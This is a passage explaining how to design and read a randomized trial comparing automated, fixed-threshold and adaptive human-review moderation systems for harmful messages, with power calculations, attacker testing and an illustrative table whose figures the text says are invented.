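The message service is about to open in a second country. It expects 1,000 of its 10,000 daily messages to come from there, and 60 of those 1,000 to be harmful. Its primary question is whether the fixed-threshold system catches a larger share of those harmful messages than the fully automated system. Managers decide that a gain of less than 4 percentage points wouldn't be worth the staff time.

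Before the trial, the team tunes the cut-offs so that all three systems have the same false-alarm rate on the tuning data. It then freezes the classifier, the starting cut-offs, the reviewers' screen and instructions, the labelling rules and the analysis code. For the adaptive system, the team freezes the starting state and the procedure for making changes. It records all of this with version numbers. Published AI results rarely come with such complete records. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them.

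All three systems make decisions on the same messages. The service acts on only one system's decisions, and reviewers don't know which system that is. The team also computes the baselines described earlier, including random routing.

To get ten separate runs of the adaptive system, the team divides senders at random into ten shares of about 1,000 messages a day and runs a separate copy of every system on each share. But each adaptive copy gets only a tenth of the usual labels and probably learns more slowly than a full-sized system, so the trial may understate the benefit of adapting.

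### Cases, reviewers and attackers

Each copy with human review gets 50 reviews a day, so each system has the full budget of 500 a day. When a queue exceeds its daily limit, the classifier decides the rest. Two reviewers work on each share, one per system, and swap systems after two weeks. The trial therefore needs 20 reviewers, each working about two hours a day.

In four weeks, the service receives about 1,680 harmful messages from the new country. The team expects the fixed-threshold system to send a fifth of them to staff, or about 17 per reviewer, and expects staff and classifier to disagree on half of those. Without clustering, the standard error of the gain would be 0.77 points. A correlation of 0.05 within reviewers gives a design effect of about 1.8, which raises the standard error to 1.02 points. Because there are only ten shares, the multiplier on the standard error rises from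 2.80 to about 3.15. The trial can therefore detect a gain of 3.2 points, or 3.9 if the correlation is 0.10.

About 25,200 harmful messages of the familiar kind arrive during the same four weeks and serve as the clean data. For the long-tail cell, the team assigns each of its 300 known recruitment messages to a random day and share. Every system decides on the message using the version of the system running that day, and staff see the message only if the routing rule sends it to them. The adaptive system doesn't learn from these messages.

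Ten attackers then test the systems over two weeks. Each takes one share and spends ten hours on each system's copy, in random order, for a total of 100 hours per system. If the ratio of one system's successful attacks to another's varies by about 30% between attackers, the trial can detect a reduction of about a quarter in successful attacks.

A separate panel labels every message from the new country on which any two systems disagree. It also labels a random tenth of the other disagreements and weights them to correct for the sampling. Each day the panel audits 50 messages drawn at random from all traffic and 50 from the new country, to find harmful messages that all three systems pass. The new-country audit should find about 84 harmful messages in four weeks, enough to estimate the total number from that country to within about a fifth.

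### Analysis and rules for deciding

For each share, the team calculates the difference between two systems' catch rates, then averages the ten differences and uses their spread to compute the interval. Because each share has its own messages, reviewers and system copies, the interval reflects all three sources of variation. As a check, the team also fits a mixed model that estimates separate effects for reviewers and messages. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) took a similar approach to reviews of scientific papers, running tests on the average for each paper and using a model of individual review comments as a check.

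The primary test uses the 5% significance limit. If the result is significant, four secondary tests share another 5% under Holm's correction. Two of them test whether the adaptive system beats the fixed-threshold system in the new country, and whether its lead over full automation is larger there than on clean data. The other two test whether attackers succeed less often against the fixed-threshold system than against the automated one, and less often against the adaptive system than against the fixed-threshold one. All other results get intervals without tests. The growth in the fixed-threshold system's gain is among them because the trial is too small to detect the expected 2 points.

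After ten days, a statistician counts how often the fixed-threshold and automated systems disagree on harmful messages from the new country, without learning which system was right. If disagreements are more common than planned, the trial can run for up to eight weeks. Schepers and colleagues prove that such a blinded check doesn't raise the rate of false positives when pairs are independent. In their simulations, with true disagreement rates between 17.5% and 30%, it kept power at about 84%. Nobody looks at the comparison until the end. Checking the results continuously, with the option to stop at any time, would require a stricter test, which in one of Kotawala's examples multiplied the required sample by 2.15. The trial stops early only for safety, if the audit shows that the miss rate of the system in use has doubled from its usual level.

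The service will adopt the fixed-threshold system if the primary test succeeds, the estimated gain is at least 4 points, and the system meets a minimum standard on recruitment messages. To meet that standard, the whole 95% interval for its catch rate must be above 30%. The adaptive system will replace the fixed-threshold system only if it meets the same standard and beats the fixed-threshold system in the new country.

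### Reading the results

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Comparison | Result | 95% interval | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary:** fixed-threshold minus automated, new country | +5.1 points | 2.8 to 7.4 | 0.0007 | 0.05 |
| Growth in adaptive system's lead over automated, clean to new country | +7.9 points | 3.6 to 12.2 | 0.0024 | 0.0125 |
| Adaptive minus fixed-threshold, new country | +4.6 points | 1.0 to 8.2 | 0.018 | 0.0167 |
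| Successful attacks, adaptive against fixed-threshold | −22% | −38% to −2% | 0.035 | – |
| Successful attacks, fixed-threshold against automated | −19% | −35% to 0% | 0.054 | – |
| Fixed-threshold minus automated, clean data | +4.2 points | 3.4 to 5.0 | No test | – |
| Growth in fixed-threshold system's gain, clean to new country | +0.9 points | −1.6 to 3.4 | No test | – |
| Recruitment messages caught, automated | 40% | 34% to 46% | No test | – |
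| Recruitment messages caught, fixed-threshold | 43% | 37% to 49% | No test | – |
| Recruitment messages caught, adaptive | 33% | 28% to 38% | No test | – |

The service adopts the fixed-threshold system, which meets all three conditions. The true gain in the new country could still be as low as 2.8 points, less than the managers wanted. To be sure of a gain of at least 4 points, they would have needed a rule requiring the whole interval to be above 4, and a larger trial.

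The adaptive system fails both criteria. Its comparison with the fixed-threshold system gave a p-value of 0.018, just above the limit of 0.0167. Holm's procedure stops at the first failure, so the attack results aren't confirmed either. Adapting may still help, since the gain is most likely between 1 and 8 points, and the small copies may have reduced it. The recruitment messages are the more serious problem, because their interval extends below 30%. The team could change how the system retrains and test it again on new messages.

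Multiplying the two attack results gives a 37% reduction in successful attacks for the adaptive system compared with full automation. That comparison wasn't among the planned tests, so it is a reason for another experiment rather than a finding of this one.

The trial also does not establish whether review helps more after the shift. The fixed-threshold system's gain grew by 0.9 points, but the interval includes both a fall and a rise of more than 3 points. Most of the practical benefit is on familiar messages, where a gain of 4.2 points on 900 harmful messages a day means about 38 more caught. The 5.1-point gain on the 60 harmful messages a day from the new country means about three more.
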